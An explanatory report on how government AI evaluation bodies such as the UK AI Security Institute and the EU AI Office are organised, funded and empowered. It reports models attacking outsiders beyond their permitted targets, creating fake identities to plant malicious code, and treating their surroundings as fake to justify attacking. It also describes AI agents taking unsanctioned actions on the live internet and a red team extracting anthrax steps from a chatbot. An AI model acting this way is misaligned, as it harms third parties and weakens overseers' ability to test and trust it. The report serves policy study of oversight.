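# How to organise government AI safety evaluation bodies and set their performance targets

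## What government AI evaluation bodies do and how they are set up

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, the European Union, Canada, Singapore, France and Australia have since set up or named bodies that do at least some of this work. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Where they can, they do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. The British and American bodies began without any power to give developers orders. The effect of their findings depends on who receives them and what the recipients can do.

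The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the institute, gives two reasons for bringing evaluation into government. Most evaluation of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, not as a pass/fail test. The institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

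### What the tests look for

The founding paper set four priorities. Testers would examine whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or work towards biological and chemical weapons, and study its effects on society, such as manipulation and bias. They would also attack its safeguards and look for abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

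In all four areas, it matters whether a test measures what a model can do, how well its protections hold, or how it behaves when left alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a capability test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as the British body is now called. AISI built a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses and gave each model the single goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what the models can do than of the danger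 to any real company.

Tests of protections look more like ordinary security work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought no attacker could use them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

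Behaviour is harder to test because the testers have to build a situation in which the model could do harm without being asked to, then see whether it does. The model may also act differently if it recognises the situation as a test.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, is a behaviour test that can be followed through every stage. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model attacked outsiders during a hacking exercise that did not authorise it to. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a component that the real target uses, so that the target installs the code itself.

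An evaluation body needs an access agreement to test an unreleased model, because the model sits on its developer's machines. The agreement sets the terms on which the developer lets the body test the model, including what the body may publish. OpenAI describes its agreements with the British and American bodies as voluntary. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that government status helped the institutes to negotiate, because companies that refused risked stronger rules later. This explanation is plausible but hard to check.

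The terms decide what testers can see. For Astra, AISI worked without the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block malicious hacking, and could read the model's full chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Apollo Research, a private testing group, examined the same model in three days, with the chain of thought visible for two of them. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports Apollo's own view that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given the short window and the frequency with which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. (A private group of this kind becomes an *outside assessor*, as later sections use the term, when it tests models or audits developers under rules that a government sets or recognises.)

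Recent incidents, including one at AISI, prompted the choice of test. On 28 July 2026 the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times across several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. The Astra test simulated that kind of situation. The model received a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Its earlier attempts had all failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models played the network, the websites and the people on them, so the model could not reach real systems or people. The team had a model write 100 such scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns.

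Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. In a capability test, too little elicitation produces a falsely reassuring result. For example, AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. In a behaviour test, prodding the model can ruin the result, because the test measures what the model does unprompted. Souly and colleagues set Astra to its highest reasoning effort and started most runs from a summary of long, unsuccessful earlier work. They then used automated graders and read transcripts themselves to check that the prompts had not encouraged an attack.

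Language models graded the transcripts against detailed instructions, and researchers checked the grading. Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an open-source project, the most severe stage, in 29% of all samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. Before the malicious contribution, Astra created fake identities and made harmless contributions to the project. The report's 29% includes attempts that the simulated project maintainer blocked, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) presented them all as completed attacks.

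Within these scenarios, the 29% is a lower bound, because some runs ended only when the budget ran out. It is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, since the scenarios were built to bring the behaviour out. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, adding one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope cut the severe cases from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as permission.

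The largest doubt about this finding comes from what Souly and colleagues call simulation awareness. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes used this to justify attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the rise from one model to the next. But in one run, Astra miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and wrongly concluded that the string was synthetic. A model that can mistake real things for fake ones could make the same error outside a test, so the doubt weakens the finding but doesn't refute it.

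A result of this kind is a technical assessment, meaning a finding about what a model can do, how likely it is to do it and how sure the testers are. Policy advice recommends what government should do, which requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The distinction is not always clear. Souly and colleagues move towards advice when they call sandboxing (sealing a model off from outside systems) and monitoring increasingly critical, but they do not say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

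OpenAI published a first set of results from AISI's test on 3 September 2026 in Astra's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs, but these used an earlier, less realistic version of the simulation, so the result is not comparable with the 29%. AISI published its own report on 28 September, so for 25 days the public account of a government test was the developer's. The system card also described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks had produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The public learned only from AISI's report that Astra had done worse than its predecessors in the simulation. The two findings can both be true, because everyday coding and a staged hacking exercise are very different settings.

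OpenAI also had direct power to act because it controlled the release, and it shipped the model with classifiers and monitoring meant to stop this behaviour. AISI could publish and persuade. Under its founding paper, it shares findings, as appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. The UK government wanted companies to act on risks that governments identified, but the paper gave AISI no way to make them do so.

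Input measures count the resources a body uses, such as researchers' time and computing. Output measures count the work it produces, here a report on Astra. Outcome measures track the change that the work was meant to cause, in this case fewer real attacks by AI agents. A performance target is a stated level of some measured quantity that a body is expected to reach by a given date. Gaming is meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by running twenty shallow tests to meet a target of testing twenty models a year. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a test detects. It is probably what one would most like to know, but it is very hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the hazards. Souly and colleagues say that they are very unlikely to have found every relevant form of bad behaviour. A joint objective is a result that two or more organisations answer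 for together. AISI and OpenAI would have one if they both had to answer for whether Astra's successor still attacks outsiders.

### From two institutes to an international network

The British body grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The EU launched its AI Office early that year with the much wider task of regulating AI across the European market. The table shows what Araujo and colleagues recorded in October 2024, with the British entry adjusted to match the founding paper. It is a historical baseline, and the sums of money in particular are old.

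| Body, as named in 2024 | Host | Legal standing and powers | Funding reported | Who its results are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Created by ministers; not a regulator | £100 million at the start, then yearly funding | Developers, UK government, other countries, in part the public |
| US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | No regulatory powers | $10 million for 2024/25 | Developers; writers of standards |
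| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | No regulatory powers | Unclear | Japanese government, for test methods and standards |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Regulator under the EU's AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | The Office itself, as regulator |
| Canada AI Safety Institute | National government | Unclear in 2024 | C$50 million | Unclear in 2024 |
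| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Existing public body with a new role | Unclear in 2024 | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Unclear in 2024 |
| France AI Evaluation Centre | National government | Unclear in 2024 | Unclear | Unclear in 2024 |

Araujo and colleagues list British funding of £100 million until 2030. In the founding paper, however, the £100 million is the initial investment in the taskforce. The government also promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continuing need for it. Over several years, the two readings give very different totals.

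Among the bodies whose legal position was clear, only the EU AI Office drew its powers from legislation. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature creates it and sets its duties and powers. A body set up by ministers or by contract is easier to change or abolish.

Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave and found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluation was their core work, and research, standards and international cooperation developed around it. They thought the narrow remit was an advantage, because a small expert body that hands out no money and issues no orders needs less procedure and attracts less political friction. They also reported criticisms that the institutes were too specialised, overlapped with existing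 standards organisations, and worked too closely with the companies they tested. The last criticism is about capture, in which a public body gradually comes to serve those it is meant to examine.

The institutes were alike partly in what they intended to do. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on actual evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had said it would do no research and development of its own and would use its partners' tests.

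The British and American bodies both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and the American arrangements changed again in 2026. AISI, the British body, lists joint pre-deployment tests with its American counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It also lists a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Australia now has an institute, which signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to share research findings. The bodies also meet in an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, most recently in Seoul in July.

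The scope of testing has also widened. Early British work tested what models could do and whether their safeguards held. AISI now also tests how models behave unprompted, and it attacks the systems that companies use internally to monitor their own models. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which is closer to guidance than to measurement. Since the July incident, evaluation bodies also have to consider that they could cause harm themselves. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made to its test environment and the work that remained.

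### Five jobs that an organisation chart can join or split

Disputes about how to organise these bodies often conflate testing, which produces technical assessments, with advising, which turns those assessments into recommendations. Different organisations can do the two jobs. When AISI showed that two models could take over its simulated company network, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The Centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, Help Net Security reports.

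Setting limits means deciding how much risk is too much and recording that decision as a rule, standard or threshold. This doesn't have to be done by government. OpenAI set the threshold that shaped Astra's release in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. But in the EU, the AI Office helps set limits through codes of practice.

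Enforcing a limit means making someone comply with it. Without enforcement, compliance depends on goodwill. Of the bodies in the table, the EU AI Office most clearly has enforcement powers. It also has an AI safety unit and treats evaluating general-purpose models as core work, so it does several of the five jobs.

The fifth job, promoting the industry, is easy to overlook because it seldom appears in a testing body's own description. Besides doing safety research, the British taskforce of 2023 was meant to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. When the taskforce became the institute, only the safety work moved across, and the other two parts stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as policy functions. The institute stayed in that department too, so different teams handled testing and promotion, but a single minister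 remained responsible for both.

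## The case for a testing body inside government that advises but does not regulate

The British arrangement keeps the testing team, AISI, inside a government department and gives it no power over the companies whose models it tests. Supporters see this as a strength, because developers have less reason to keep such a team out. AISI calls itself "a startup in the government" and claims to combine the authority of the state with the expertise and agility of private companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, said government should do the testing because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He was speaking to the New York Times for a 2026 profile, which The Indian Express reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

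The arrangement works only if government can hire good testers, developers give them access and fix the faults they find, and ministers listen to their advice. The public record covers each of these conditions, though it is thin in places.

### Hiring testers at start-up speed

In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth says that when he became the body's chair in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, who advised its minister on AI policy. A department in that position has to take a developer's word for what a model can do. He argued that government could keep up with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate", and he set out to build a team that worked like a technology company, releasing early versions of its tools and improving them in use. One early release was Inspect, free software for running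 evaluations, which other governments and some developers have since adopted.

A testing body inside government has to hire under civil service rules. British departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which can be slow, although the Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government, and they cite the Commission's account of urgent and specialist recruitment. They add that AISI did this while paying less than the private sector, so something besides pay must attract people. It is probably the work itself, early access to unreleased models and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose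 AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

The institute had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The number of models tested grew more slowly. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reports that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. DSIT put the total at more than 30 in July 2026, so a much larger team took well over a year to test about as many models again. This does not necessarily mean the team became less productive. The Astra evaluation alone needed 100 simulated scenarios, which is far more work than putting a standard set of questions to a model, and the number of models tested is a poor measure of how well they were tested.

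AISI says it receives £66 million a year. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, but doesn't give the period it covers. If it covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article in favour of the British model, puts the American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year.

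### Why developers let the testers in

A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be giving it evidence for a later penalty, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose as little as the law allows. If the tester can only advise, the company risks bad publicity, which the access agreement limits, and an awkward conversation with ministers. The company also gets its model tested by skilled people who try to break it and can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking.

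AISI's access has been unusually good. DSIT reports agreements with the major frontier developers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In the public description of its resources, AISI mentions pre-deployment access but not how many days testers usually get. The length of access matters a good deal, as Apollo Research's three days with Astra showed.

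It is harder to show that AISI gets this access because it has no regulatory powers. Japan's institute has none either and did not get access to Mythos, so lacking powers is clearly not enough. Companies probably work with AISI in large part because of its money, skill and links to the intelligence agencies.

Araujo and colleagues suggested a rival explanation, that companies cooperate because refusing could bring stronger rules. This fits the British record about as well. Ministers were already planning in 2024 to put AISI on a statutory footing, and Narayan said in August 2026 that the government would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary. Although AISI had no powers, developers have therefore long faced the possibility that the government would create some.

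New powers would make companies more guarded if they cooperate because AISI can't punish them, but if they cooperate to head off a law, a firm promise never to legislate would weaken AISI's position. Britain has neither given AISI new powers nor ruled out legislation for good, so the claim that companies cooperate more with a tester that has no powers is plausible but largely untested.

### Fixing faults before the public meets them

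The New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI passes results like this to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said.

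Confidentiality serves safety, because publishing a working attack before the company fixes the flaw would give it to anyone who wanted anthrax. It also makes it easier for the company's engineers to admit that the attack worked. Ilott and Leung say AISI can't publish all its results because the material is sensitive. Because AISI doesn't certify models, a company can't present a private round of repairs as government approval.

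The government claims good results from this process. Its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits AISI with helping companies to find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, said AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write of dozens. These figures are vague and count only the vulnerabilities found. Better evidence would be the number that developers fixed before release and the share of those fixes that held when AISI attacked again.

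By the time of the New York Times profile, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These results are good evidence that the testers are competent and that companies let them test properly. They are weaker evidence that private feedback solves the problem, because developers were still releasing models with serious gaps after more than two years of receiving it.

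### A short line to ministers

AISI's staff and advisers have unusually close ties to decision-makers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In 2024 its advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its directors can write directly to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, evaluation findings inform day-to-day contact with companies, national security partners and other governments.

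A body without regulatory powers can also give earlier warnings. A regulator that wants to stop a release needs evidence that will survive a legal challenge, while an adviser can tell a minister that a half-finished test looks worrying and withdraw the warning days later if it proves to be a false alarm. With models arriving every few weeks, an early, uncertain warning may be more useful than a well-supported one that comes late. But this depends on the minister wanting to hear such warnings, and people outside government can't easily find out what happened after a private one.

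### No statute protects the institute

By October 2026 the arrangement was facing harder questions. In a PoliticsHome article, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose and described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

The oldest worry about such a body is its legal position. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, which means it is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence. On 14 February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months and notes that bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside the institute's scope. Bias had been part of one of its four founding priorities.

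On 22 July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirms that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT in October. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI also moved to the Cabinet Office, so AISI again shares a department with people whose job is to promote the technology.

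Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake" that would waste time. Staff who could earn more elsewhere are presumably quicker than most to leave.

Supporters can reply that being easy to move has also helped AISI. It now sits at the centre of government, and the minister for AI attends cabinet. Three months after the reorganisation, the government promised the extra £120 million. AISI also kept testing, and published its Astra report that September. On scope, Ilott and Leung had already described the gravest risks as the institute's particular focus before its name changed, and AISI still lists human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas. So far, ministers have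 narrowed and moved AISI but also increased its funding. The next ministers could just as easily cut it, and Rost points out that nothing would replace it.

AISI's own leaders originally supported a statute. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung called the planned statutory footing a critical step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed. A legislature could separate the two by protecting AISI's existence, budget and right to publish without giving it any authority over developers. That would answer most of this objection without affecting the argument about trust, but AISI would lose some of the flexibility that let it change its work quickly as the models changed.

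### When access stops

Voluntary access to models can be fragile, as AISI found in 2026. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations.

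Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had already acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of models that represented jumps for the whole industry, and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

The government announced on 12 October that AISI could again test the leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press report of the request, on 24 September, and the first report of its reversal. The gap was longer for Anthropic's model because de Zoete's letter came before the 24 September report. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about permanence, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models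 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The episode counts against the British model because it shows that trust between testers and companies doesn't secure access when the companies' own government objects. But there is no sign that either company had come to distrust AISI, and a British law might not have helped. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule requiring tests before a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Political bargaining restored access, and it helped that a minister had a direct stake in the institute.

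Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on seeing models early. They want it to help British firms become trusted assessors, make Inspect an industry standard and deepen its research on problems such as verifying what AI agents have done. They admit that helping firms in this way would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. These are sensible ways to keep the institute useful, but none of them gives government time to prepare before a dangerous capability reaches the public, as early access does.

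Rost's criticism is broader. He rated six ways of governing AI on a four-point scale and gave AISI the lowest grade, "failing", for corrigibility, by which he means whether outside bodies have the authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system. Any purely advisory body would fail that test by definition, so the grade reflects AISI's design more than its performance. The companies' voluntary commitments got a better grade, "strained", because companies can at least correct their own models. The British model relies on AISI to find faults and on companies to correct them, but Rost grades the two separately. He was also the only rater, and he accepts that others might grade them differently. His underlying point still holds, because the arrangement has no next step if AISI finds a fault and the company declines to act.

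### Whether close ties soften the findings

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI as a place where researchers could look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. But AISI has its own conflict of interest, because a tester that needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Testers could do this without being dishonest, by accepting a short deadline, agreeing to a delay or choosing the milder of two accurate sentences.

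AISI also works with the companies as a partner. It widened its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and several of its leaders came from Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It says it supports companies' safety-related decisions. If its researchers help design a safeguard that its red team later attacks, the institute is partly evaluating its own work.

AISI's published findings do not appear lenient. Its report on Astra was less favourable than OpenAI's own account, and its testers have said publicly that they found major gaps in every leading model. Rost rates the institute's accountability "adequate", largely because it publishes more than any voluntary scheme run by companies.

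But outsiders can judge only what AISI publishes, and softening would mostly show up in what it leaves out. As Rost notes, nobody is required to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. MPs learned about Mythos 5.1 because de Zoete wrote to them. Without any new power over developers, AISI could go further and regularly publish a list of the models it had asked to test, which it received and how many days it had with each. Developers would have to agree to this in their access agreements, and their willingness to do so would be a fair test of how much the trusted relationships are worth.

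## The case for a regulator with legal powers, separate from the tester or merged with it

A published list of refusals would embarrass a developer, but it would not get AISI access to the model, or help if AISI found a serious fault that the company would not fix. Supporters of legal powers argue that someone in government must be able to demand access to a model and stop its release. They disagree about whether the testers should hold these powers. A committee of British MPs wants AISI to remain an expert adviser and a new regulator to handle enforcement. The European Union has put testing and enforcement in the same office.

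### The MPs' plan for a separate regulator

The British plan comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November. Five weeks earlier, the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. At the same session it put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

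The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards. Three bear directly on testing, including access and verification. No statute entitles AISI to see a model, and independent evaluators outside government have no guaranteed access either. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and both truthfully report that they had followed their own rules, although only one withheld its model.

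AISI still lacks the power to stop a release. When it and a company disagree about a model, the company decides. Delay does the most harm with open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence for those decisions, and a separate regulator would enforce them. The regulator could require independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its operator could not control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims. A material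 change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

To regulate GPT-6 Astra this way, ministers would first have needed to set a limit, for example that a model must not attack systems outside its permitted targets. AISI would have sent its finding to the regulator, which could have made OpenAI prove, before releasing the model, that its classifiers and monitoring prevented such attacks. But AISI had designed its scenarios to provoke attacks, so a rule of "no attacks" would let a single bad run in an artificial setting block a release. If the rule instead allowed attacks in some percentage of runs, the result would depend on whose scenarios the regulator used. The committee lists missing definitions of harm and risk thresholds as the first gap, and this is probably the hardest one to fill.

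The committee also calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. But the £400 billion is a possible gain from AI, not from regulating it, so it is little help in judging whether a new regulator would be worth its cost.

### The government's first reactions

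Departments normally reply to a select committee's report within two months, which gave ministers until January 2027. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, gave an early reaction on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned him. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange, contains four principles that Burnham wanted other countries to discuss: humans should be able to control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies.

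Byrne said Burnham's principles echoed his committee's report. The two overlap on verification and incident reporting, but Burnham's principles don't include a regulator. Burnham wanted people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, but didn't specify who would intervene or under what law. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also created a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline that offer, so the arrangement remains voluntary for now.

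British governments have kept the option of legislation open for years. In February 2024 the previous government said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the Commons science committee then asked it which criteria, such as a level of model performance or of computing power used in training, would trigger legislation. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 Narayan still named no trigger more specific than the voluntary arrangements failing to protect the public.

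The government moved a little further that autumn. In a letter to Byrne's committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said he would look at how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. These measures could limit the damage from a dangerous model, but they wouldn't give AISI access to a developer's systems before release.

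### The EU office that tests and enforces

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs). These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

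The Office's powers build up in stages. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model if this material is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

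A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Office on test methods and on which models pose systemic risks. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The panel can thus formally raise a danger that the Office's staff have missed or would prefer not to pursue. But the Commission chooses the panel's members and decides how to respond to an alert.

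Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It can fine developers for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a demand for information or giving a misleading answer. AISI has no comparable powers, so if a company gives it only three days with a model, or an incomplete account of its safeguards, AISI can only complain.

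The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the fines did. During that year the Office relied mainly on guidance, informal contact and a code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta was still bound by the Act and had to show in some other way that it complied.

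A few months of fining power is too short to show whether penalties make developers more careful or more open. A contested case could also take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. If a case against an AI developer took that long, the company would probably have replaced the model several times before it was fined. Powers to demand information and access can work faster and may prove more useful than fines.

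The Act also gives the Office less control over releases than the British committee wants for its regulator. A developer can put a model on the EU market without the Office's approval, although the Office can act against a dangerous model.

### Proposals to give one British body all the powers

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to merge testing and enforcement and to control AI much more tightly than the EU does. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which predates the abolition of DSIT, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A company would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and would have to submit plans for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence to operate more than 10^17 FLOP per second of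 computing power. Firms that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would apply even to small facilities. Its threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is the combined performance of about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in AI data centres. A facility of that size would have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the training licence applies. The low threshold would make it harder for a developer to spread a large training run over many small sites, but the regulator would also have to process applications from many operators who could not train a frontier model in any practical length of time.

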